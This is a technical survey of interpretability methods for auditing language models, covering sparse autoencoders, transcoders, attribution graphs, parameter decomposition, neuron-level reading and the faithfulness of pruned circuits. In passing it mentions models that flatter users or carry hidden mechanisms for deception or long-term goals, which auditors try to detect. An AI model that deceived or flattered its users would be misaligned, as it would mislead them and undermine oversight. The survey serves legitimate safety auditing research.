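The best-known graphs come from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they show two mechanisms that few people would have guessed from its answers alone. When the model wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were active before it began the second line. It had apparently chosen its rhyme in advance, and interventions on the features supported this. When it added 36 and 59, one feature represented a sum of roughly 40 and 50 and another represented a last digit of 5, which together gave 95.

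Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have since reimplemented the method for open models including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 features per layer to look for planning circuits in the Qwen-3 family.

Freezing the attention patterns simplifies the arithmetic but removes part of the explanation. A graph can show that a head copied information from one token to another, but not why the head attended to that token. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so an auditor still has to choose which prompts to trace.

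### Finding concepts that nobody named

An SAE learns its own concepts, so unlike a concept bottleneck, it doesn't need a list of them before training starts. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) base the best argument for SAEs on this difference in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They distinguish acting on a known concept, as in "does this text mention dogs?", from discovering an unknown one, as in "what do the most popular headlines have in common?". SAEs have done worse than simple methods on large tests of detecting and steering known concepts. Peng and colleagues do not find this surprising, because an SAE computes its code from the activations, so the code cannot contain more information than they do. However, a simple classifier cannot discover unknown concepts, because someone has to choose the concept it detects.

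Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on vectors representing news headlines, selected the features that best predicted how many readers engaged with each headline, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain subject attract more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than direct prompting, topic models or word counts. In another study, Movva and colleagues used SAEs in a similar way on data about which chatbot responses people prefer. They found that people often preferred toxic responses, which developers who train a model on such data would want to know.

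This procedure can work even when some features are unreliable. Once a researcher has used a feature to identify a candidate concept, they can label the texts for that concept directly and test the hypothesis without using the feature again. The test has to use new texts to rule out chance correlations. It can remove false candidates, but it can't find concepts missing from the dictionary.

The argument relies on selected successes and failures, and several of the successes concern patterns in data rather than hidden behaviour in a model. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that some researchers consider known concepts more important than unknown ones. An auditor often has to deal with both, for example by first discovering that a model flatters its users and then reliably detecting when it does.

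### Dictionaries of different sizes

Features split as the dictionary grows. A small dictionary may have one feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, while a larger one has separate features for its letters, its digits and encoded ASCII. If the small dictionary contained the model's real features, the larger one should add missing features and leave the others unchanged.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in the smallest. Adding such features to the smaller dictionary generally improved its reconstructions, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information.

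Larger dictionaries also combined concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe every coloured shape, but two must be active for each. With nine features, one for each combination, only one must be active, so training for sparsity favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square". To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. The second SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the original features are not merely sums of simpler ones.

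Dictionaries of the same size can also contain different features. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B from different random starting points. Roughly 30% of features had a close match in the other transcoder when each had about 32,000 features, but only about 2% did when each had a million.

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. This is reasonable for generating hypotheses, because an auditor can test each one separately. It is much less satisfactory for compiling a complete inventory of what a model represents, because the inventory depends on the size the auditor chose.

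### Absorption

Splitting is often harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found separate features for words starting with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L", and an auditor could easily identify and use both. Absorption is more dangerous because a feature that seems to have a clear meaning fails to activate in some cases where it should.

Chanin and colleagues give the example of a feature in Gemma-2-2B that is active on most words starting with "s" but not on "short", which has its own feature. The "short" feature represents the first letter in place of the general feature. Its direction includes a component for "starts with s", and when they removed that component, switching the "short" feature off no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter.

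A sparsity penalty favors absorption whenever one concept always accompanies another. Suppose that "short" and "starts with s" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and that an SAE's penalty is the sum of its activations. With separate features, the word "short" needs two activations of 1, so the penalty is 2. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions gives the same reconstruction with one activation of √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41. In a simulation with four known features, the SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another.

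Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and concluded that changing the dictionary's size or sparsity is unlikely to be enough to fix it. An inactive "deception" feature would give an auditor weak evidence of honesty, because a more specific feature, perhaps for deception about money, might be active instead. Peng and colleagues note that newer designs reduce absorption. One, the Matryoshka SAE, trains nested dictionaries so that a small set of general features must also reconstruct activations without the specific ones. An auditor who already knows which concept to look for can also avoid the problem by labelling texts directly.

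### What the reconstruction leaves out

Researchers can measure how much a translation loses by putting the reconstruction back into the model and seeing how much worse its predictions become. The result depends heavily on the baseline. With the 16-million-entry SAE in place of one layer's activations, GPT-4 kept 98.2% of its performance, where 0% is its performance with those activations set to zero. But zeroing the residual stream ruins a model, so even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues preferred to measure how much training compute a model would need to predict as well as GPT-4 did with the SAE in place, which was 10% of what GPT-4 had used.

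Few researchers report this stricter measure. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) knew of no other published figure for an SAE or transcoder when they wrote *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a digest of the original paper, gives a different measure for Anthropic's attribution graphs. With the largest cross-layer transcoder in place, the model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts.

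Researchers usually add back the part of the activations that the dictionary missed, representing it in the graph as error nodes. The model's output on the prompt is then unchanged, and the graph shows how much of the effect passes through unexplained parts. However, an auditor cannot interpret an error node, and the behaviour under investigation may depend on it.

Reconstruction error is also an imperfect guide to how well a replacement layer preserves a model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active ordinary neurons in an MLP layer and trained a simple linear correction for the output. The result matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, although it reproduced the layer's output less accurately. Some of what transcoders learn to reproduce must therefore have little effect on the model's predictions. Transcoders were much better at detecting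 narrow concepts. The researchers looked for features that detect particular two-word phrases and checked the text that activated each one most. The transcoder features responded to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the neurons did so in almost none.

### Making the computation sparse

Goodfire objects that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) decode a model's activations rather than the model itself. A layer can have sparse codes at its input and output even though nearly every input feature affects nearly every output feature. Jacobian SAEs address this by training the two codes together, with a penalty that pushes most entries of the Jacobian towards zero. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of each output feature with respect to each input feature. Since these derivatives describe small changes around one input, an auditor still has to check whether the same connections matter for other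 inputs.

Parameter decomposition instead splits up the weights. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) looked for components that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed for any one input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computation the method needs, and Bushnaq and colleagues then applied it to a small but complete language model.

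The method splits each weight matrix into a sum of rank-1 matrices, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction, like a rank-1 LoRA update. A small additional network estimates which of these parts the model needs for each token. It must be possible to remove the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the model's output. This is stricter than removing them all at once. If one part raises a score by 3 and another lowers it by 3, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone does, so both count as needed. During training, an optimiser searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage, and the parts are adjusted to withstand it.

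In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, the method found about 10,000 parts in use, and an average token needed 205 of them. When allowed four times as many parts, the method used nearly the same number, whereas the number of transcoder features grew with the dictionary. The method therefore seems to avoid feature splitting. It also covers attention, which attribution graphs hold fixed. One pair of parts made several heads attend to recent tokens, and removing the pair's query part sharply reduced that attention.

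The decomposed model's predictions are still much worse than the original's. It performed as well as a model trained with 8% to 27% of the original compute, depending on how the researchers removed the unneeded parts. This compares well with the 10% for GPT-4, where the SAE replaced only one layer, but the two models differ so much that the comparison is rough. The decomposition was also more accurate than transcoders at a given sparsity when each method used its usual training, but this advantage disappeared when both had the same training objective. When an optimiser chose removals that would do harm, it did moderate damage with 20 steps and destroyed the predictions with 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such removals would not be desirable, but this leaves open how much resistance an auditor should require.

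A commenter on the Alignment Forum post about the paper doubts that the most important mechanisms are sparse. A mechanism for deception or for pursuing a long-term goal might be useful on a large share of tokens, especially after the later stages of training. The method can represent a mechanism used that often, since the two parts behind attention to recent tokens are needed on more than 96% of tokens. However, it penalises parts for being needed often, and any method that favours rarely used parts may split a strategy that is always in use into many fragments.

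## The case that ordinary neurons can be read directly

Researchers who use sparse training, narrow layers or learned dictionaries assume that an auditor cannot make sense of a dense network's own neurons. In an early paper on sparse autoencoders, Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". In 2026, several groups challenged this assumption for the MLP neurons of modern language models. If they are right, an auditor can avoid the errors that a learned dictionary introduces and use the same method at every stage of a model's training.

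The older evidence was mixed. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) showed one neuron that responds to French text and another that responds to six unrelated phrases. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2013 report by Szegedy and colleagues that individual neurons in image models seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. It also cites Geva and colleagues, who found an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns per neuron in a small language model.

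### Where to look for a neuron

In many recent language models, an MLP neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the vector x that it reads from the residual stream:

h = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

The first factor is a gate. SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, so the gate is nearly closed when g · x is strongly negative. When the gate is open, the activation h has the same sign as u · x. The neuron multiplies a fixed vector w by h and adds the result to the residual stream. It can therefore push the stream along w or in the opposite direction, and researchers often treat these two "poles" as separate units. The layer's output is the sum of all its neurons' contributions.

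Some earlier comparisons between neurons and SAE features used the entries of this summed output as the "neurons". Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this put neurons at a disadvantage. The nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit separately, which encourages features to align with individual units during training, but there is no similar pressure for them to align with entries of the output. When Arora and colleagues used the activations h instead, circuits became about 100 times smaller.

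### Subject-verb agreement with 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features on a standard test of grammar. Llama 3.1 8B has to continue a sentence such as "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". For each of the test's four sentence patterns, the researchers selected a circuit using 300 pairs of sentences, with a singular subject in one sentence and a plural subject in the other, and evaluated it on 40 new pairs.

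They measured the model's preference m for the right verb, which is the difference between the scores of the two verb forms. To test a circuit C, they froze every unit outside it at its average activation and calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the intact model and ∅ is the model with all the units frozen. Suppose the preference is 4 in the intact model, 0 with everything frozen and 3.6 with only the circuit running. Faithfulness is then 0.9. They also froze the circuit and let everything else run. If the preference falls to 0.4, the score for this second test, which they call completeness, is 0.1. A perfect circuit scores 1 on the first test and 0 on the second.

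Choosing the circuit requires estimating how much each neuron matters. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves an activation gradually between its values on the two sentences and averages the gradient along the way. It took ten backward passes through the model and gave noisy results. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which needs only one pass.

1. Run the model normally on the sentence.
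2. Treat each nonlinear operation as multiplication by a constant, fixed at the value that gives the correct output for this sentence. SiLU turns 2 into 1.76, so RelP treats it as multiplication by 0.88. The true gradient at that point is 1.09, which would credit the input with 2.18, more than the whole output.
3. Halve the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities. Otherwise each factor would receive credit for the entire product, and the total would be twice too large.
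4. Multiply each neuron's gradient by the difference between its activations on the two sentences, and keep the neurons with the highest scores.

With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features, but RelP eliminated this difference. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to achieve nearly perfect scores on both tests. Arora and colleagues used the simplified model in steps 2 and 3 only to choose the neurons, and tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

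The connections between these neurons are much less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness, an average of 100 per neuron. A small set of active neurons can therefore still have too many connections for someone to follow by hand. Arora and colleagues also left the attention heads running normally, so their neuron circuits don't explain how information about the subject reaches the verb.

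### From Dallas to Austin

A second test by Arora and colleagues required two steps of reasoning. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Anthropic researchers had used a cross-layer transcoder to trace these steps in another model. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Arora and colleagues automatically selected 257 neurons, then picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups the Anthropic researchers had found, including neurons for Texas and neurons that promote the names of capitals.

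The groups were tested by multiplying their neurons' activations by a constant. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing five of the six groups altered the model's top answer in the expected way, but changing the "state" group did not. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

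This is good evidence that some individual neurons have a readable role in reasoning and can be found without a dictionary. It is weaker evidence that the whole circuit is readable, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons for their clear descriptions and left out the other 234. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They recommend comparing any new dictionary method with neurons to determine how much the dictionary helps.

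### The dispute over superposition

Small circuits don't explain why some neurons respond to apparently unrelated things. If superposition is the reason, the network could have combined its features in many equally good ways, so an auditor learns almost nothing from which features share a neuron. Cammarata thinks that researchers, including himself, misread the early evidence for superposition. He no longer believes that the car feature was stored in dog neurons, and he has also reinterpreted the neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, he now thinks this neuron detects a V shape common to both.

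Such explanations are easy to find after the fact, because most pairs of objects have something in common. A better test would be to check whether the neuron activates for V shapes that belong to neither cats nor cars. Even if the explanation is right, an auditor who sees this neuron activate still needs other evidence to tell whether the picture contains a cat.

Cammarata's more general explanation is what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one pattern during training and extends to neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who examined only the finished neuron might conclude that it combines unrelated patterns, but its history shows how they are connected. This would make the combinations less arbitrary than superposition implies, but not always obvious, and an auditor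 may not have access to earlier versions of the model.

He also blames the architecture of InceptionV1, the image classifier behind much of the early evidence. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with architectural improvements that engineers had later introduced to help deep layers learn. He judged 99–100% of the neurons in that version's last layer easily interpretable. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had one for each kind.

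The comparison is strong evidence that architecture affects readability, because the size and data stayed the same. But the original architecture still produces messy late layers when retrained, so the result does not show that every existing network is readable. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an even older image classifier, the main directions of variation in the activations give more complete and understandable explanations than neurons do. Architectural faults might explain this too, but showing that would require a similar retraining experiment on AlexNet.

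For language models, Cammarata's evidence is more preliminary. From audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly nine in ten neuron poles do one main job, often alongside smaller related ones. About 7% do two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Results from 2023 were much less favorable. In Anthropic's study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

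Cammarata warns that his percentages depend on how many weak activations a researcher counts and on what counts as one job. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump, which could reasonably be considered one job or several. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

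None of this rules out superposition in the more crowded residual stream, where features may overlap even if each neuron has a single job.

### Sparse, describable and predictable

Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, tested the claims about language models more systematically by studying Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Both works come from Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so benefits if people believe that networks can be understood.

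To measure sparsity, they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero for each token, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. With a starting loss of 2, the model would give the correct next token about 6% less probability on average. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

To find out whether neurons have a few identifiable roles, researchers traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. They then grouped similar cases into "modes". A neuron could respond to varied texts and still have one mode if the model used it the same way each time. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One exception was a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers also examined random directions as a baseline.

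They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions, which they tested in several ways.

- **Detection:** A language model used the description to predict whether a passage would activate the neuron. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation:** A model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting these predictions for the real activations recovered 73% of the damage that could be repaired after switching the neuron off.
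- **Writing new inputs:** A model used the description to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy because it uses random text for comparison. A description that only mentions American states would usually distinguish a passage about Colorado from a random one, but not from one about Utah. The other two tests are more demanding. Simulation requires predicting how strongly the neuron activates at each token, and the third test produces inputs that the researchers had not used to find the neuron's meaning. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are polysemantic.

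### More neurons in larger models

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), tests whether the sparsity result holds in other models. It covers 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each one, inneratom-ai measured the smallest number of neurons that can be kept on each token without raising the loss by more than 2.9%.

| Dense model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
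|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

As Gemma 3 models get larger, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so larger models still give an auditor more to read. The 92.2% from Tigges and colleagues somewhat overstates how sparse their model is, because they left its shared expert, a block that processes every token, untouched. With that block included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12% were enough.

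These numbers are compatible with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found, because their circuit only has to preserve the preference for one verb form over another, whereas the neurons in the table have to preserve the entire prediction on ordinary text. An auditor may need a few hundred neurons to trace one choice but hundreds of thousands to understand everything the model computes at one token, even if each neuron has a clear meaning.

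Average loss is also a poor measure of rare behaviour, since a model could lose an ability that matters on one token in a million while barely changing the average. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) writes that researchers originally turned to interpretability partly because models can behave in new and harmful ways in unexpected situations. Weak activations that hardly matter on ordinary text could matter in those situations.

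### What a neuron adds

Most descriptions of a neuron rely on the inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap, working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, also examine the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and the vector promotes the word "John" in both cases. An automated description based on the neuron's inputs did not mention the name.

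Shone and Dunlap read neurons' outputs with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates a direction in the middle of a model into concepts that people can read. The lens uses the model's derivatives, averaged over many token positions. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

The 99% figure is a share of sampled cases, so it does not mean that 99% of neurons have only one meaning. A neuron could add one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, and neither case would count as adding both at once. The figure also depends on how well the lens works. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions contribute very noisy derivatives, which distort the average. They also report that a version of the lens designed to discard poor readouts reveals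 the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

Shone and Dunlap used interventions to address two other objections to reading neurons directly. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They also switched off neurons to see how models recall facts. They usually had to switch off many before a model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be readable, although an auditor who finds one of them has found only part of the mechanism.

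### Why other tests give neurons poor scores

These results seem to conflict with the poor description scores of dense neurons in the *Sparse Transformer* study. Much of the difference may come from what the researchers measured. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that a unit can pass one test for having a single meaning and fail another. For example, it might play a single causal role but have no short description. The John neuron would do badly on a test of its automated description even though its output is clear. The 200-neuron circuits do not depend on descriptions.

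The two studies also tested descriptions differently. The descriptions in the *Sparse Transformer* study were based only on passages that activated a neuron, whereas Tigges and colleagues used agents that could run experiments, and they concentrated on strong activations. Better descriptions may account for part of the higher scores, but only testing both methods on the same neurons could show how much.

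Model size probably matters too. The *Sparse Transformer* models were tiny, and Cammarata found that neurons in smaller networks cover broader concepts, which may be harder to describe precisely. But extra width alone raised the dense models' scores only slightly.

Models also differ in architecture. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated neurons may let a model store more features without becoming less sparse, and that mixture-of-experts models enforce sparsity by sending each token to only a few blocks. Sorting tokens this way can also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens the model sent them. The neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering method grouped the tokens instead, so much of the effect came from the sorting. This may not hold for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B,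 where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. inneratom-ai has not yet tested that model.

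## Whether small explanations describe what the model computes

A short, readable explanation of a neural network can be wrong. Researchers usually find a circuit by searching for the fewest units that still give the right output when everything else is removed. The full model may rely on these units too, or they may give the right output only because the rest of the model is missing. An auditor cannot tell which is true from the size of the circuit.

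### A circuit for a nonsense task

In early 2026, Drori, a member of the Anthropic Fellows Program, replicated Gao and colleagues' work on weight-sparse models and tested whether the circuits found in such models were faithful. He trained sparse and dense models on short, simple stories, then pruned them to find circuits for three tasks. In the easiest task, the model continues a sentence about Rita with "she" or one about Leo with "he". In the second, the sentence contains two names, as in "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", and the correct pronoun, "him", refers to the first. In the third, the model chooses between a full stop and a question mark.

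The results mostly agreed with the original one. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked readable.

Drori then changed the first task so that the correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Training on ordinary stories would not teach a model this rule, but pruning still found about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95% accuracy. The original task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so circuit size is somewhat informative. But 30 nodes is few enough that a researcher who found a circuit of that size for a sensible task would probably believe it.

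He also compared the nodes of his circuits with the same nodes in the full model. In one pronoun circuit, the only remaining attention head attends equally to every token, because pruning removed the nodes that determine where it attends. The circuit still works because the values the head copies are large for names and close to zero for other words. In the full model, the same head attends back specifically to the name, so the circuit omits an important part of the computation. Other nodes had a different meaning in the full model. For example, one node detected questions in the circuit, but its activation in the full model did not distinguish questions from statements.

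The most worrying result for auditors is that a pruned circuit can fail to predict what the full model does on other kinds of sentences. For the task with two names, Drori pruned using only sentences in which the names had different genders. On those sentences, a model can find the right pronoun either by matching the first name or by choosing the pronoun that does not match the second. The two rules disagree when both names have the same gender. On such sentences, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it must mostly match the first name. Drori pruned this model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when the names had the same gender. An auditor who pruned only once could easily have found one of these circuits and predicted the opposite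 of what the model does.

### How removed parts cancel out

Pruning can find such circuits because it removes nodes selectively. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after a male name six nodes change the score for "is" by +2, +1, +1, −2, −1 and −1. These changes add up to zero, so the full model doesn't favor "is". If pruning removes the three negative nodes, the other three raise the score by 4 and the circuit confidently predicts "is". Those three nodes are part of the full model, but there the other nodes always cancel their effect.

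A model with thousands of nodes has so many possible combinations of nodes that, for almost any output, at least one combination will produce it. Earlier researchers used similar methods to extract good image classifiers from networks with random weights.

Layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size, makes the problem worse. Suppose 100 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, for a total of 10, and the whole vector has size 50. After rescaling to size 1, the component in that direction is 10/50, or 0.2. A circuit that keeps only five of those nodes adds 0.5 in that direction, but if pruning has also shrunk the whole vector to size 2.5, the rescaled component is again 0.2. The circuit's answer then looks as strong as the model's, although the circuit is missing 95 of the 100 nodes that contributed to the model's answer.

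When Drori fixed the rescaling factors at their values in the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Fixing the factors did not reliably make the circuits faithful. On the task with two names, it helped circuits from a larger model handle new sentences but made circuits from a smaller model worse at handling them.

These results may overstate the problem for the original circuits. Gao and colleagues replaced removed nodes with their average activations, whereas Drori set them to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits. He now thinks averages might have been more faithful, but with them even the simple pronoun task would have needed about 100 nodes. The bracket-counting circuit that Gao and colleagues found also passed a harder test, correctly predicting a failure of the complete model on long lists.

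Drori blames the pruning method and does not conclude that sparse training is a mistake. He suggests changing the method to search for faithful circuits, then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. He expects attribution graphs to be more faithful than his circuits because the procedure that shortens them does not directly search for whatever gives the right output. This is plausible, but he did not test it.

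### Removing parts at random or adversarially

Parameter decomposition uses a stricter test: the output must stay roughly the same when any combination of the parts judged unimportant is removed. A circuit should also pass this test if the nodes outside it do not matter. In the example above, restoring the three negative nodes at various strengths would move the score for "is" anywhere between 0 and 4, showing that the circuit is unfaithful.

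*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* gives the test as a formula. Each part of the weights has an importance g between 0 and 1 on a given input, and the test multiplies the part by

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A part with importance 1 always stays fully on. A part with importance 0 can have any strength, and a part with importance 0.8 can vary between 0.8 and 1. The output should not change for any choice of the r values. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore call a set of parts mechanistically faithful only if every larger set that contains it also produces the right output.

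Nobody can check every combination, since even 100 unimportant parts have 2¹⁰⁰ subsets. Researchers can sample combinations at random or search for the most harmful one, and the two approaches can give very different results. Suppose a circuit leaves out 1,000 nodes, of which 500 each raise a score by 0.1 and 500 each lower it by 0.1. Restoring a random half of the nodes typically moves the score by about 1.6, because most of the effects cancel. The most harmful combination restores only the nodes that lower the score, which reduces it by 50.

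An adversary this powerful can also make a good explanation fail by adding up hundreds of effects that are just noise. Researchers therefore have to limit it, for example by making it choose one set of nodes for a whole batch of inputs rather than a new set for each input. How much to limit it is partly a matter of judgement. An auditor who expects unusual inputs has reason to make the test stricter, because those inputs may activate combinations of nodes that ordinary text does not.

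Arora and colleagues found circuits of about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement, but these have not necessarily passed such a test, because they froze all the other neurons at their averages. They chose neurons by individual scores instead of searching for a combination that worked, which makes a misleading result from cancellation less likely. Restoring random subsets of the frozen neurons would show whether cancellation affected the result.

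A more obvious check is to remove each node separately and see whether the circuit contains the nodes whose removal harms the model most. All of Drori's circuits did badly on this check. However, the missing nodes were often active on nearly every input and had no apparent meaning. He suspects that many merely keep activations in their normal range, so he isn't convinced that a good explanation has to include them.

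### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Even a circuit that passes these tests may not be the only one that does. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* cites work that found several very different circuits for one task in a single language model, each of which preserved the model's behaviour. If researchers catalogue mechanisms in a sparse model and then look for them in a dense one, as proposed, they may therefore find different circuits even if the two models work in the same way.

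The paper compares a dense model with one in which 75% of the weights are zero, both trained to choose steps in simple logical proofs. When the researchers compared groups of connections, the two models' circuits overlapped little, sometimes about as much as they would by chance. The ten most important attention heads seemed to overlap much more, but many heads had equal scores, and the procedure always broke ties the same way. When the researchers broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. Someone who reported only the first comparison of heads would have concluded that the two models share a mechanism.

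The same study also included proofs that required the sparse model to combine rules it could apply separately. The researchers identified nodes that appeared in the circuit for a combination but not in the circuits for its individual rules. Removing these nodes made the model worse at the combined proofs but left most of its accuracy on the single rules intact. The circuits had therefore distinguished the ability to combine rules from the ability to apply each one, and a developer might want to study these separately.

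Having few weights does not guarantee a simple computation. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports on vision transformers pruned after ordinary training. In one of them, removing the 70% of weights with the smallest values increased the share of the model's nodes in a circuit by an average of 3.75 percentage points. A different pruning method increased it by 1.46 points. Not all such increases in this model were statistically clear. The pruned circuits contained 3.1 to 8.7 times fewer weights, so an auditor would have fewer connections to follow, but between slightly more nodes. These results do not directly test models trained to be sparse from the start, which have a chance to reorganise their computation.

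### When a single weight matters

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied one weight at a time in an otherwise intact model instead of searching for circuits. Removing only one weight at a time prevents the effects of multiple removals from canceling each other out. They measured how much each weight's removal changed the model's predictions at every token of a large text. A language model then examined the places where the predictions changed most and wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each specifying when the weight should matter. For one weight, the best function checked whether the current word was "import" or "from".

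To score a function f, they compare the model's loss in four conditions. L₀ is the loss of the intact model and L∅ the loss with the weight removed everywhere. L(f) is the loss when the weight is present only where f is true, and L(not f) the loss when it is present only where f is false. The two scores are

recovery = 1 − (L(f) − L₀) / (L∅ − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L(not f) − L₀) / (L∅ − L₀)

Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.300, and removing the weight raises it to 2.310. Putting the weight back only where f is true lowers the loss to 2.301, so recovery is 90%. Putting it back only where f is false lowers the loss to 2.308, so the inverse is 20%. A good function has a recovery near 100% and an inverse near 0%. The "import" weight scored 100% and 0%.

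The overall score is the lower of recovery and 1 − inverse, and a weight passes at 0.75. The function must also be false for at least half of all tokens, because a function that was always true would have perfect recovery while explaining nothing. A function that is true at a random 40% of tokens would have a recovery of about 40% and an inverse of about 60%, so it would score about 0.4. With the limit of half of all tokens, random functions score at most about 0.5.

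Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then tested each function on text that the language model had not seen. Their strictest measure, the robust rate, uses ten separate samples of text and counts a weight only if its average score is reliably high. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | Same text | New text, one sample | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
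| Sparse, stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

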